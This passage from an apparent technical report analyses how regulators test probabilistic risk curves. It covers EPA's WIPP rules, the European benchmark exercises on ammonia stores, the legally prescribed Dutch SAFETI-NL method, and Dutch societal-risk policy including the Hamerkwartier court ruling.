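EPA added that it did not need a cautious percentile because the rule already contained "many inherently conservative assumptions". Neither of its two examples supports this well. The first, sampling from the full range of each parameter, makes the mean more accurate but not more cautious. The second is a provision that lets analysts omit any category of event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in 10,000 years. That threshold is low, but omitting events can only lower the curve. Ten omitted categories just under the threshold, each causing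 a release of more than ten units, could together account for almost all of the permitted probability of 1 in 1,000. EPA guarded against the worst abuse by requiring broad categories, so that DOE could not split one cause into many small ones and discard them all.

A stronger reason for using the mean is that it doesn't depend on how analysts separate chance from ignorance. EPA noted that DOE had drawn this distinction largely for computational reasons, and some quantities could go on either side. Suppose a release above one unit has a probability of 0.16 if there is brine beneath the waste and zero if there isn't, and brine is 50% likely. An analyst who treats the brine as an unknown fact about the site gets a family in which half the curves lie at 0.16 and exceed the limit. One who treats it as chance, varying from one simulated future to the next, gets curves that all lie at 0.08 and comply.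 The mean is 0.08 in both cases. A percentile rule would have given DOE an incentive to move quantities that threatened compliance from the outer loop to the inner one.

The older regulations already suggested using a single averaged curve. *Radiation Protection Programs* (2015), the volume of federal regulations that includes Part 191, defines a performance assessment as an analysis that combines its estimates into "an overall probability distribution of cumulative release" as far as practicable. Sandia also pointed out that Appendix C of Part 191, guidance EPA published in 1985, described showing compliance with a single curve. EPA replied that this guidance was not binding, was not written with WIPP in mind and did not specify what level of confidence to require.

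In 1995 EPA asked whether DOE should combine all parameter values in one curve. EPA thought this would avoid the choice between mean, median and percentile, but would make it hard to see which parameters were responsible for the result. Drawing new parameter values for every simulated future produces the mean curve, so EPA would still have been choosing the mean, though less openly, and the single curve would have hidden the spread from the public.

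The final rule requires both the mean and the median to comply with the separate limits on radiation doses to individuals and contamination of drinking water. Including the median seldom makes a difference, because it is usually lower than the mean.

NRC staff objected to the whole approach, advising EPA to delete section 194.34 and instead ask DOE to discuss alternative models, the caution in its assumptions and the sensitivity of the results. EPA kept the statistical requirements but promised to examine these matters too, and the 1997 recalculation suggests that the promise was serious. If EPA had dropped the numerical rule, however, nobody outside the agency could have checked whether its final judgement followed from the curves.

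### Futures fixed by regulation

The family of curves leaves out some of the largest uncertainties about WIPP because the rule replaces them with fixed assumptions. EPA found no acceptable method for predicting society, science or language thousands of years ahead. It therefore told DOE to account for changes in geology, groundwater and climate over the 10,000 years but to assume that everything else stays as it is today.

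For drilling, DOE must use the average rate over the previous 100 years in the surrounding Delaware Basin, an oil and gas region. It may not assume that drillers will notice the waste and stop. For mining, the rule sets a chance of 1 in 100 per century that somebody will extract all the known minerals within the site's boundary, or about 63 per cent over the whole period. DOE may claim some credit for warning markers and archives, but only for several hundred years.

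The mean curve therefore gives the probability of a release if drilling continues as it did in the twentieth century. Nobody can say how close this is to the actual probability. Another submission from the Attorney General's office made this objection in general terms, arguing that a mean that depends on fixed hypotheses is a sensible test only if the hypotheses are cautious overall, and that EPA had not shown that they were. EPA replied on legal grounds that the health assumptions belonged to the earlier disposal standards, which it could not reopen in this rule. The assumption about inattentive drillers is plainly cautious, but the assumption of a constant drilling rate could be wrong in either direction.

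The law requires EPA to decide every five years whether WIPP still complies. EPA's *CARD34 Results of PA* (2006), from the first of these reviews, applied the same requirements for presenting and sampling the curves. EPA recertified the site in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. In the original application and the 1997 recalculation, no curve came near either limit. Later curves could have come near or crossed a limit without preventing recertification, because the rule requires only the mean of the curves to comply.

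## Benchmark exercises and the Dutch prescribed calculation

At WIPP, one agency spent years checking one applicant's curves. Authorities that license chemical plants have hundreds of sites to judge, and the calculations come from many consultancies with their own software and failure data. Whether a plant is judged compliant may therefore depend on who did the calculation. Researchers have measured this dependence since the late 1980s in benchmark exercises, in which several teams analyse the same installation. The Dutch government responded to the results by prescribing the whole calculation in law.

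### The spread between teams

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran a benchmark exercise from 1988 to 1990. Eleven teams from different European countries analysed an ammonia store, and according to Abrahamsson their risk estimates varied greatly. A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams, including HSE and TNO, also analysed an ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, and connections for ships, lorries and a pipeline. All the teams received the same documents, joined the same site visit and saw the answers to one another's questions.

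Six teams calculated frequencies. The seventh only counted how many independent safety barriers would have to fail before each accident could happen, so it produced no F–N curve. The results of the others lay far apart. (A risk contour joins the places where the yearly chance of death has a given value.)

| Result | Lowest team | Highest team |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths N at which the F–N curve reaches 10⁻⁵ per year | 20 | 2,000 |
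| Average radius of the 10⁻⁵ individual-risk contour | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Average radius of the 10⁻⁶ individual-risk contour | 820 m | 1,676 m |
| Distance at which a burst pressurised tank could kill 1 per cent of people, in unfavourable weather | 570 m | 3,800 m |

One very pessimistic team accounts for part of the spread. Without it, the range in the first row is 20 to 200 deaths.

All six curves were above the Dutch limit line, which allows only 10 deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, so the teams would have agreed on the verdict. But the organisers had invented a dense population close to the plant to make differences between the teams visible. At 10⁻⁵ per year, the lowest curve was 4 times the limit for the same number of deaths, and the highest was 40,000 times. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so a hundredfold difference in deaths became a ten-thousandfold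 difference in these ratios. If the population had been a tenth as dense, each accident would have killed about a tenth as many people, and the two ratios at that frequency would have been about 0.04 and 400 (extending the line below 10 deaths). The teams might well then have disagreed about compliance.

### Why the teams disagreed

Much of the disagreement was about how often equipment fails. For one pipe, one team analysed a length of 5 metres while the others used between 500 and 1,500 metres. Some teams assumed that a pipe was in use all year, and others assumed a few hours. Teams sometimes took different figures from the same database.

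The organisers then specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked the teams for new frequencies. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change.

| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe between tank and ship | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
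| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the lorry unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a lorry's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

In the second round, shared assumptions almost removed the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe, but they barely reduced it for the ship unloading arm and increased it for the lorry's tank, where one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues' figures are therefore less encouraging than their summary, which gave a spread of one to two orders of magnitude with the lorry unloading arm as the only exception.

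These figures can also be used to check the error factor of 10 at the worked site. Six random draws from a lognormal distribution with that error factor typically span a factor of about 35, close to the second-round spread for the pressurised tank and the 4-inch pipe. A factor of 10 is therefore a reasonable guess for such equipment. The spread for the lorry unloading arm would correspond to an error factor of about 500. Most of that spread comes from one team, which split the failure into four causes, found data for one and guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of its total.

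The teams also differed over how much refrigerated ammonia evaporates, rather than dissolves, when it spills onto water. Their estimates ranged from 8 to 60 per cent, which reflects a gap in scientific knowledge. They disagreed about the refrigerated tank because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the tank vanishes and releases everything at once, others that the inner steel tank fails while the outer concrete wall holds the liquid, and one that 40 per cent of the roof opens.

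Lauridsen and colleagues called the part of the spread that comes from analysts' own choices "operational" uncertainty. It is a problem for every test that relies on a family of curves, because an analyst who has settled on one meaning of "rupture" will not assign a probability to the others. An older European exercise on the reliability of technical systems found that single teams' error bands were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A family of curves from one consultancy is therefore probably too narrow, and a crossing probability calculated from it may be far too low or too high, depending on which side of the line the consultancy's assumptions put the curves.

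The teams agreed better on how to rank the accidents. All six teams that used frequencies put the rupture of a lorry's tank among the least likely. An operator deciding what to fix first could have used almost any of the six analyses, but an authority comparing an F–N curve with a limit line needs absolute values.

### A narrower Dutch exercise

Dutch analysts already had common guidance in the 1990s. The *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2018), a manual from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), describes four "coloured books". The Red Book covers how to determine probabilities, the Yellow Book how substances escape and spread, and the Green Book what poison, heat and blast do to people. The Purple Book supplies the remaining data and assumptions.

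In 2001 RIVM tested whether the coloured books produced uniform results. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002) reports the test, which compared five sets of tools on an imaginary plant at a randomly chosen place in the Netherlands. The participants had instructions to follow the books, but each deviated somewhere because their software required it, a rule was impractical or they disagreed with a rule on principle. The results still lay largely within one order of magnitude. Differences were small for accidents that the books described and larger for others.

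RIVM considered this a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. It expected little further progress unless the books became legally binding, because permit authorities were unlikely to notice deviations or insist on correcting them. The contrast with ASSURANCE suggests that common guidance removes much of the spread, although the plants and teams also differed.

A tenfold spread is still large for a pass-or-fail test. If five consultancies' results were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around the worked site's mean-curve ratio of 0.81, they would run from about 0.26 to 2.6. The operator could then pass by choosing a consultancy that tended to produce low figures.

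Abrahamsson concluded from the European exercises that comparing results with risk criteria becomes "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless analysts describe and discuss the uncertainties. He was thinking of Sweden, where local authorities were starting to adopt criteria although the country had no standard for risk analysis. He had found widely differing methods, models and assumptions in about twenty Swedish analyses. He was less worried about comparisons between similar options, such as two routes for a road, because the same errors affect both.

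Abrahamsson saw two options for regulators. They could set conditions for good analysis and leave the choice of method to the analyst, as the EPA had done in a 1997 policy on probabilistic risk assessment. Or they could prescribe the models and most of the values, as the Dutch guidelines did, and so take over some of the responsibility for the uncertainty. He thought that target risks might make sense only with such standardisation, but feared that it would discourage better models and the search for site-specific data.

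### One program, one manual, one curve

The Dutch government went further than the coloured books and prescribed the calculation. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013), in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, trace the reason to the 2004 decree on hazardous sites. The legislature knew that nobody can identify a single correct result, but for the sake of legal certainty it did not want the choice of model or an expert's judgement to largely determine whether a site had reached a limit.

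In 2006 the government therefore selected one computer program, SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of a commercial package. It made the program compulsory in 2008, together with RIVM's manual. The resulting calculation has six steps:

1. The analyst divides the site into standard types of equipment, such as pressure vessels, pipes and pumps.
2. For each type, the analyst takes the accident scenarios from the manual. A storage tank has three: it releases everything at once, empties within ten minutes, or leaks through a 10-millimetre hole.
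3. The manual gives each scenario a fixed frequency. For the sudden failure of a pressure vessel this is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, whether the vessel contains steam, liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) or chlorine.
4. The analyst enters the substances, quantities, pressures and surroundings. The program calculates how the release spreads and whom it kills, mostly with settings that the analyst may not change.
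5. The program produces individual-risk contours and one F–N curve.
6. The authority checks that no homes or schools lie inside the 10⁻⁶ contour and compares the curve with the orientation value.

Prescribing the program alone would not have been enough to ensure consistent results. Kooi, Laheij and Uijt de Haag (2015), in *QRA method for land-use planning around natural gas production*, calculated the flow from a broken pipe at a gas site with three models from SAFETI-NL and found that the results could differ by up to a factor of ten in complex cases. They wanted instructions detailed enough to leave no room for personal interpretation, which opponents could easily challenge in court.

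Under this system the official never sees a family of curves. For the worked site, every consultancy would report a ratio of 0.3 and the site would pass if the manual's frequencies were the medians, but the ratio would be 3 and the site would fail if they were the 95th percentiles. The operator and the neighbour can no longer argue about the error factor, because the people who write the manual have already settled it.

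It is hard to say where the prescribed curve lies within the family of curves it replaces. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, explain that RIVM now reports both a 50 and a 95 per cent confidence limit when it derives a failure frequency, and uses the higher value where possible. Older choices were not always cautious. A curve that combines older and newer inputs is neither a mean nor a percentile curve, and two sites with the same curve may have quite different chances of exceeding the line.

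The rules allow an operator to propose a different model if it makes a relevant difference to the planning decision, works demonstrably better for the case, is well documented and is available to other companies. The last condition prevents one company from gaining an advantage through a private model. In the first five years, RIVM recorded only two requests. It rejected one at once for lack of information. The other concerned a model that predicted shorter flames at a gas-processing plant, and RIVM was prepared to accept it once other companies could use it.

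### The road tanker at the filling station

The Hazardous Substances Council, which advised the Dutch government, tested the method on a single accident, in which an LPG tanker's tank bursts during unloading at a filling station. The liquid boils almost instantly, and the gas ignites in a fireball. Engineers call the bursting and boiling a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE). This accident determines the safety distances around Dutch LPG stations, so its assumed frequency affects where people may build houses.

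Van Xanten and colleagues, who wrote up the Council's study, varied that frequency for a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year and receives tankers without heat insulation.

| Assumed explosion frequency during unloading | Distance from the filling point to the 10⁻⁶ contour |
|---|---|
| Prescribed value | 50 m |
| 1.5 times the prescribed value | 100 m |
| 10 times the prescribed value | 190 m |

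A 50 per cent change in the frequency thus doubles the distance and quadruples the area in which homes are forbidden. Uijt de Haag and colleagues at RIVM acknowledged this kind of sensitivity and explained that, with only a few scenarios, individual risk may hardly change over hundreds of metres. For example, a fireball that kills everybody within 150 metres and has a frequency of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year produces no 10⁻⁶ contour. If the frequency rises by half, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, a contour appears at 150 metres.

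An F–N curve changes less abruptly, since a 50 per cent higher explosion frequency raises it by at most 50 per cent. This could still change the verdict for a site just below the line, but a site well below it would still pass.

The uncertainty about the frequency is much larger than 50 per cent. For fixed installations, HSE used a BLEVE frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, which is 40 to 140 times the Dutch value. Van Xanten and colleagues needed an extensive investigation to trace the Dutch figure to three studies from 1969, 1974 and 1975, mainly of steam vessels. A Dutch study of six industrial installations near Rotterdam, begun in the late 1970s, had reduced the failure frequency from these sources by a factor of at least ten without a thorough argument. Later reports repeated the reduced figure and gave the impression that it rested on newer data.

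The Council found further problems with the manual. According to the Purple Book, analysts should add 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year to a vessel's failure frequency if they cannot exclude collisions or human errors such as overfilling. That would raise the basic figure elevenfold. RIVM's manual left out this addition on the presumption that every site has the standard safeguards. The manual also made the chance of immediate ignition depend on the size of the release, although it physically depends on the cause. A fire that heats a tank until it bursts will always ignite the gas, while a collision may not.

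However, the Dutch method is pessimistic about harm. For the fireball from a 26.7-tonne tanker, the prescribed formula gives a chance of death above 50 per cent within 200 metres. HSE's formula gives 130 metres, and one from a standard textbook gives 70. The area within 200 metres is 2.4 times the area within 130, so in an evenly populated district the Dutch formula would predict very roughly 2.4 times as many deaths as HSE's. On a line with a slope of 2, that multiplies the ratio by about 5.6, which only partly offsets the low explosion frequency.

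### Constructed robustness and equal treatment

Van Xanten and colleagues accepted that the prescribed method gives very stable results, but argued that this robustness is "constructed". The results agree because the manual forbids analysts to vary the inputs, and the agreement hides how much small changes in the assumptions would matter. The title of the Council's 2010 advice had called the calculations a ritual for licensing. The government's reply, *Veiligheidsregio’s* (Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu, 2011), summarised the advice as a call to make the method more relevant to safety.

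The Council is right that agreement between analysts is no evidence for a figure they must all use. In ASSURANCE, estimates of the frequency of a burst pressure vessel varied 33-fold between six competent teams. Prescribing one value hides such disagreement without showing which team was closest.

Prescribed numbers can be wrong and still lead to fair decisions. If every frequency in the manual were ten times too low, comparing the calculated curve with F = 10⁻³/N² would have the same effect as comparing the correct curve with F = 10⁻²/N². A regulator who found the outcomes too lenient could lower the line or raise the frequencies. This calibration works only if all analysts make the same errors. If they choose their own methods, two identical plants may get different verdicts, and moving the line cannot correct that.

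This defence works best for errors that affect all sites equally. If the manual's frequencies are ten times too low for pressure vessels but correct for pipes, the line is too lenient for LPG depots and about right for refineries with long pipelines. Lowering the line would then make it too strict for the refineries. The same problem arises when some frequencies are more uncertain than others. A regulator who wanted to test the mean could use a single factor to convert medians to means only if all equipment had the same error factor, because the gap between mean and median widens as the error factor increases.

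The Dutch authorities set the limit line and chose the program separately. Lauridsen and colleagues listed F = 10⁻³/N² as the Dutch criterion in 2002, four years before the government chose SAFETI-NL. But RIVM later tried to keep the results steady. The manual justified its treatment of ignition by the wish "to remain in agreement with previous QRAs as much as possible". Van Xanten and colleagues took this as proof that policy had been put ahead of physics. It can also be read as an attempt to preserve the calibration, because a better ignition model would in effect have tightened or relaxed the criterion without any decision by the legislature.

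In their own evaluation, Uijt de Haag and colleagues stressed the practical gains. Inspectors have the same program as the consultancies and receive the input files, so they can check a calculation, and they have found reports that did not match their input files. Authorities and operators argue less about methods, and the remaining departures from the standard are better justified. Uijt de Haag and colleagues concluded that uniformity had increased substantially, but they gave no figure for the spread before and after.

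Some variation between users must remain, because the analyst still decides how to represent a complex plant in the program. About 190 organisations had a licence for SAFETI-NL in 2010, and each needed only one employee to have completed a four-day course. Together they produced only about 250 risk analyses a year, so many users had little practice. The quality of the analyses varied widely, and some users treated the exercise as filling in a form. In response, the authorities planned to let only a few groups of experts approve calculations.

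Fixed frequencies also remove an incentive that the mean and percentile tests provide. An operator who inspects vessels more often, trains staff better or commissions a study to narrow the error band usually gets the same curve as before. Kooi and colleagues found too little data to say how the thickness of a gas pipe's wall affects its failure frequency, so under their method an operator who installs thicker pipes gets no reduction in calculated risk. Similarly, the program assumes people escape from a fire's heat within 20 seconds, whether schoolchildren or residents of a nursing home.

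These objections matter more for some uses than for others. The prescribed calculation is valuable as a rule for deciding permits because operators cannot choose whichever method gives them a favourable result. But it is a poor guide to which safety measure to install, and it cannot support an official's assurance to a family that their risk is below one in a million per year. Van Xanten and colleagues suggested either supplementing the calculation with other safety information or relying less on absolute limits. They also proposed including the uncertainty explicitly by Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence comes in. That would again produce a family of curves and raise the question of which test to apply.

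Analysts outside the Netherlands seldom face either constraint. Pasman and Rogers observed in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that independent analysts' results can still differ by orders of magnitude and that few analysts report uncertainty ranges. Pasman had taken part in the Council's study of the LPG tanker.

### Comparisons with other countries' methods

If the Dutch numbers were badly wrong, one might expect other countries' methods to give very different results for the same plant. *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* (Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine, 2011) tested this on an imaginary fuel depot. INERIS, the French institute for industrial safety, analysed the depot under French rules, and RIVM analysed it under Dutch ones.

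In France, the operator chooses the method and has to justify it to the authorities. The analysis should cover every conceivable major accident, place each one in a probability class (most of which span a factor of ten), and count the people exposed to dangerous effects instead of predicting deaths. The Dutch method uses a short fixed list of accidents because it is designed mainly for reproducible results. The two institutes therefore chose different scenarios, with different probabilities and damage areas.

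Yet the areas in which the two countries would ban new buildings were largely the same. An isolated house just south of the depot was also a problem in both analyses. French rules would lead to its expropriation, while Dutch rules did not formally require its removal. For the depot as a whole, the Dutch F–N curve was well below the orientation value, whereas the French assessment put the depot in a middle region where the authority can ask for further improvements.

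Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble (2011), in *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, compared the British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods for an imaginary LPG plant and found that they differed greatly but led to similar safety distances. This is reassuring given the large gap between British and Dutch explosion frequencies, and suggests that differences elsewhere in the calculations partly cancel out.

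Both comparisons support the Dutch zones more than the Dutch curve. Distances are less sensitive than F–N curves to errors in the number of deaths, and in ASSURANCE, too, the 10⁻⁶ contours differed only twofold. The match between France and the Netherlands does not show that either method is correct, or that prescribing the calculation is unnecessary. The only French team came from the national institute, so the exercise could not measure how much French consultancies would differ from one another.

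### Updating a calculation that is law

By 2013 the legally prescribed SAFETI-NL was already lagging behind the international version of the package, as Uijt de Haag and colleagues admitted, because every update required a change in the law and a survey of its effects on land use. They feared that the cost of redrawn contours would keep new science out of the method. RIVM and its partners drew up a procedure for updating the method, the *Protocol aanpassing rekenmethodieken Externe Veiligheid*, which sets out who must take which steps.

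According to RIVM's *Risk calculation methods*, the method still consists of a program and a manual. In August 2024 the ministry drafted a regulation to replace both from 1 January 2025 with Safeti-NL 9.2 and the January 2025 edition of the *Rekenvoorschrift omgevingsveiligheid* (calculation rules) (Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Wijziging van de Omgevingsregeling (aanpassing Safeti-NL en Rekenvoorschrift omgevingsveiligheid)*, 2024). Among other changes, the new program has better models for gases heavier than air and for burning jets of hydrogen. Since the Environment Act dropped the compulsory F–N curve, the main outputs are individual-risk contours and "attention areas", where people indoors may lack protection against an accident.

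Before adopting the new version, RIVM commissioned a study of 59 companies, 40 of which the researchers picked because the changes might affect them. The area inside the 10⁻⁶ contour stayed the same or shrank at two thirds of the companies and grew at 19. At one of those 19, a building that needs protection, such as a home or school, now fell inside the contour.

The ministry concluded that the new version was acceptable because it had so few consequences. This approach is sensible and keeps the old criterion roughly consistent with the new calculation. But it also means that the case for adopting better science depends partly on how many compliance verdicts would change. To limit disruption, the draft lets pending applications continue under the old version. The company with the newly affected building may eventually have to take measures, even though its plant has not changed.

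## The Dutch societal-risk value in land-use decisions

SAFETI-NL and its manual gave a Dutch council a single F–N curve for each hazardous site, but the societal-risk line was only an orientation value, which could be exceeded with a justification. The line's effect on building therefore depended on what counted as a justification and who checked it.

### From limit to orientation value

Officials in the province of Groningen were the first to propose a policy on societal risk, in 1977. Pieter Jan Stallen, a professor at Leiden, recounts the history in an appendix to *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011), a report by DEGAS, the Dutch government's expert group on aviation safety. A national proposal followed in 1985, a year after the disasters in Bhopal and Mexico City. Stallen writes that until those accidents the environment ministry had intended to abolish its external-safety department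 and had the letter ready to send.

The first official policy paper, from 1988–89, called for the same limit for the same effect, whatever the source of the danger. An advisory committee had warned in 1983 that a risk people accept from LPG is not automatically acceptable from other industries. By 1996 the government used the word "limit" only for individual risk. Its paper on the transport of dangerous goods (Tweede Kamer, 1996) allowed local authorities to make exceptions even to that limit, with the approval of the ministries concerned. For societal risk it gave only "orienting" values, which for each kilometre of a route were 10⁻⁴ per year for 10 deaths and 10⁻⁶ per year for 100. These are ten times the values for sites. A legal definition in the Staatscourant (2002) likewise tied "limit value" to individual risk, and the 2004 decree kept the distinction.

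*Societal Risk and Urban Land Use Planning* (Geerts, Heitink and colleagues, 2016) explains that the ministry commissioned studies in the mid-1980s of what would happen if it adopted a particular reference value, and based the line on the results. The numbers therefore did not come from a theory of how much disaster a country can bear. The paper calls the line a "calibration value" and denies that it was ever a statutory criterion for accepting risk.

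The policy's official purpose was to indicate the possibility of social disruption. A steep slope fits that purpose if disruption grows more than proportionally with the size of a disaster. Stallen objected that the number of deaths is a poor measure of disruption. The 1978 disaster at the Los Alfaques campsite in Spain killed 217 people and injured about as many. The 2001 explosion in Toulouse killed 30 people and injured roughly 300 times as many as it killed. On a line with a slope of 2, an accident like Los Alfaques must be about 52 times rarer than one like Toulouse, even though Los Alfaques injured far fewer people.

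Two advisory councils complained that the same orientation value applied to an LPG filling station and to a chemical complex with many installations, according to the Ministerie van VROM, the former environment ministry. This is a practical example of Evans and Verlander's inconsistency objection, since ten small sites can each reach the value while a complex with the same total risk exceeds it. Stallen wanted authorities to disregard the orientation value for single sources and start from the combined risk of all sources in a region.

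### What new homes do to the curve

The binding limit of 10⁻⁶ per year applies to the risk at a given place. Analysts calculate this risk for a hypothetical person who stays there outdoors and unprotected, day and night, so it overstates the risk to any real resident. The calculated risk does not depend on how many people live nearby.

A housing plan can raise societal risk without any change to the plant. If it doubles the number of people within reach of every accident, each accident kills about twice as many. The Dutch limit is a quarter as high for twice as many deaths, so the intolerability ratio quadruples. At the worked site, the ratio of the median curve would rise from 0.3 to 1.2, but the 10⁻⁶ contour would not move.

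According to Geerts and colleagues, councils found this hard to accept. The councils could see the individual-risk contour on the planning map and check that the new homes lay outside it. Once they knew the plan met the legal safety standard, they did not understand how safety could still be a problem.

### The duty to justify

Article 13 of the decree required a council adopting a plan for land near a hazardous site to account for the societal risk. The council had to compare the curve with and without the plan, and explain why the benefits of the development justified the risk. The regional safety authority advised on how well the emergency services could prepare for a disaster and limit it, and on whether people could get themselves to safety. Provinces could also step in, and one province's policy rule in the Provinciaal blad (2015) allowed it to issue an instruction or go to court if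 a municipality had ignored societal risk in a plan that might push the curve over the line.

Plans with little effect on societal risk needed less justification. *Risicoberekeningen hogedruk aardgasleidingen ontwikkeling Zutphenseweg 52 te Laren*, a risk calculation for a building plan near gas pipelines, lists the conditions for a "limited" justification. One was a societal risk of at most a tenth of the orientation value. Another was an increase in societal risk of less than 10 per cent, provided the F–N curve stayed below the orientation value.

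The condition on the increase is less sensitive to uncertainty than the condition on the level. It compares two runs of the same calculation, so an error in the pipeline's failure frequency affects both equally and cancels out. The error does not cancel out in the condition on the level, although a factor-of-ten margin roughly matches the spread RIVM found between Dutch analysts using the coloured books.

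Many authorities did not fully meet the decree's requirements. Stallen cites a 2009 study by the ministry's inspectorate, which found that authorities had fully met their duties in 18 per cent of 28 planning cases and 38 per cent of 13 permit cases. The inspectors left out another 26 cases because their files contained too little information. If those count as failures, authorities fully met their duties in about 10 of 67 cases. The officials blamed the number of rules and their constant changes.

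Geerts and colleagues report that councils did no more than present the curve that the law required. They also report that fewer than 5 per cent of curves exceed the line. The line may have restrained builders and companies, but the ministry had studied the consequences before choosing it, so it may have picked a value that few sites would exceed.

### The Hamerkwartier ruling

The country's highest administrative court examined such a justification in a case about the Hamerkwartier, an industrial district in Amsterdam (Raad van State, 2024). The plan was for about 350 homes and a primary school, the first stage of a redevelopment with at least 6,000 homes. Albemarle, a chemical company just east of the district, appealed. The redevelopment's nearest residents would live about 150 metres from the company. The accident in dispute was a toxic cloud of nickel hydroxycarbonate, a powder delivered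 by tanker and stored in silos.

At the worked site, the operator had an interest in a low curve. Albemarle argued that the council had made its risk look too small, because it feared that thousands of new neighbours would hamper its business and block its expansion. The parties disagreed about several inputs:

- **Deliveries.** The permit assumed 17 bulk transfers of the powder a year. Albemarle had applied for 90 more and said it now wanted 120 more. If accidents increase in proportion to transfers, this choice changes their frequency by a factor of six to eight.
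- **Toxicity.** Nobody had established how the chance of death depends on the dose of this powder, so the analysts had used a standard substance instead. Albemarle's own calculation from 2019 admitted that this could make the risk too high or too low. RIVM had found the scenario correctly modelled, but Albemarle wanted the council to wait for a function specific to the powder.
- **The effect of the homes.** The council had not calculated it. It relied on "expert judgement" that the societal risk would not rise, and on a consultancy's argument that the effect was negligible because the homes lay outside the 10⁻⁸ individual-risk contour.

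The consultancy's argument is weak for a dense plan. The Dutch limit drops below 10⁻⁸ per year at about 316 deaths, and a development with 350 homes and a school can easily hold more people than that. An accident rare enough to leave the homes outside the contour could still push the F–N curve above the limit.

In January 2023 the court appointed STAB, an independent expert body, to compare reports from two consultancies and determine whether the curve exceeded the orientation value and by what percentage. On 13 March 2024 the court upheld Albemarle's complaint about societal risk. Soer and Sillevis Smitt (2024), who annotated the ruling for a law journal, list three failings: the council had lacked complete and correct information, had not explicitly weighed the interests, and had paid too little attention to the increase in societal risk and to the fact that it already exceeded the orientation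 value. The change from industry to housing made this more serious. In a later ruling on the neighbouring plan, the Raad van State (2024) confirms that its Hamerkwartier decision led to the first plan being annulled.

The court reviews whether a council's decision is lawful and leaves the planning judgement to the council. It did not hold that a curve above the line rules out housing. In an earlier case it had also faulted the reasoning behind a plan that increased an existing exceedance, because the authorities had not explained why the increase was acceptable when the emergency services could not fight the disaster effectively. In both cases the council could try again with better reasons.

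### Whether an uncertain line should bind

One argument for a soft standard is that the calculated risks are uncertain. DEGAS argued that planning restrictions should be weaker where a model predicts poorly, and that some way from an airport the calculated risk may be almost indistinguishable from random scatter. It therefore advised against any societal-risk norm for aviation. Models of chemical accidents have a more definite source, but the argument still applies. If the line were a hard limit, the worked site's neighbours could lose their housing plan because of a ratio of 1.2, which no analyst could reliably distinguish from 0.9. A duty to justify also lets the council consider things the curve leaves out, such as the need for homes.

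The inspectorate's figures suggest that many councils did not even look for reasons, which is worse than the obvious danger that a council will always find some. The duty was enforced in Amsterdam because a company with lawyers and technical experts took the council to court. The people who would have lived in the 350 homes could hardly have sued, since most of them did not yet know they would live there.

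A soft line is also a crude way to allow for uncertainty, because the council sees one calculated curve and may accept an exceedance whether the error factor behind it is 3 or 100. The doubts about toxicity came out in the Hamerkwartier dispute only because the parties contested the inputs.

### Attention areas since 2024

On 1 January 2024 the Environment Act replaced this test with attention areas, which show where people indoors may lack protection. The Hamerkwartier case still fell under the old law because the draft plan dated from 2021. There are three types of area:

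| Attention area | Where its edge lies |
|---|---|
| Fire | Heat radiation from a burning pool or jet reaches 10 kW/m² |
| Explosion | Heat from a BLEVE reaches 35 kW/m², or the pressure from another explosion reaches 10 kPa |
| Toxic cloud | People indoors could still die from exposure, up to a maximum of 1,500 m for planning decisions |

For permits and on the public map, the toxic-cloud area keeps its full calculated size. The Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for municipalities by a network of safety experts, explains that the accident that could kill people indoors at the greatest distance sets the boundary, provided its frequency is above 10⁻⁹ per year. At the time, officials were still discussing whether to raise this threshold to 10⁻⁸ per year.

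Frequency therefore matters only at the threshold, so the map is far less sensitive than an F–N curve to epistemic uncertainty about frequencies. The tank failure at the worked site has a median frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁸ and an error factor of 10. More than 99 per cent of the family lies above the 10⁻⁹ threshold and would produce the same area. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, about 78 per cent would do so. The drawback is that an operator who makes the tank failure ten times rarer, at 3 × 10⁻⁹, gets no smaller area under the 10⁻⁹ threshold.

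The official reasons for the change do not include uncertainty. The decision notes of the infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van IenW), *Kamerbrief aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), say that societal risk had led to complicated calculations that only specialists understood, and that administrators mostly failed to justify their decisions. The 2020 guide adds that safety entered planning too late, when a council could only test a finished design. Geerts and colleagues, some of whom worked for RIVM, did discuss uncertainty when they proposed zones based on accident effects. They considered the exact edge of a zone a matter of expert consensus, less important than a story about fire or gas that residents could follow.

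When consultancies calculated the areas in 2020, the chemical industry objected to their size. A working group of companies and local and regional authorities pointed out that the toxic-cloud calculation put the boundary wherever the concentration reached, even briefly, a level that threatens life after 30 minutes of exposure. A cloud that passes in a few minutes gives a much lower dose than 30 minutes at that level. The ministry agreed to base the area on dose, which accounts for duration.

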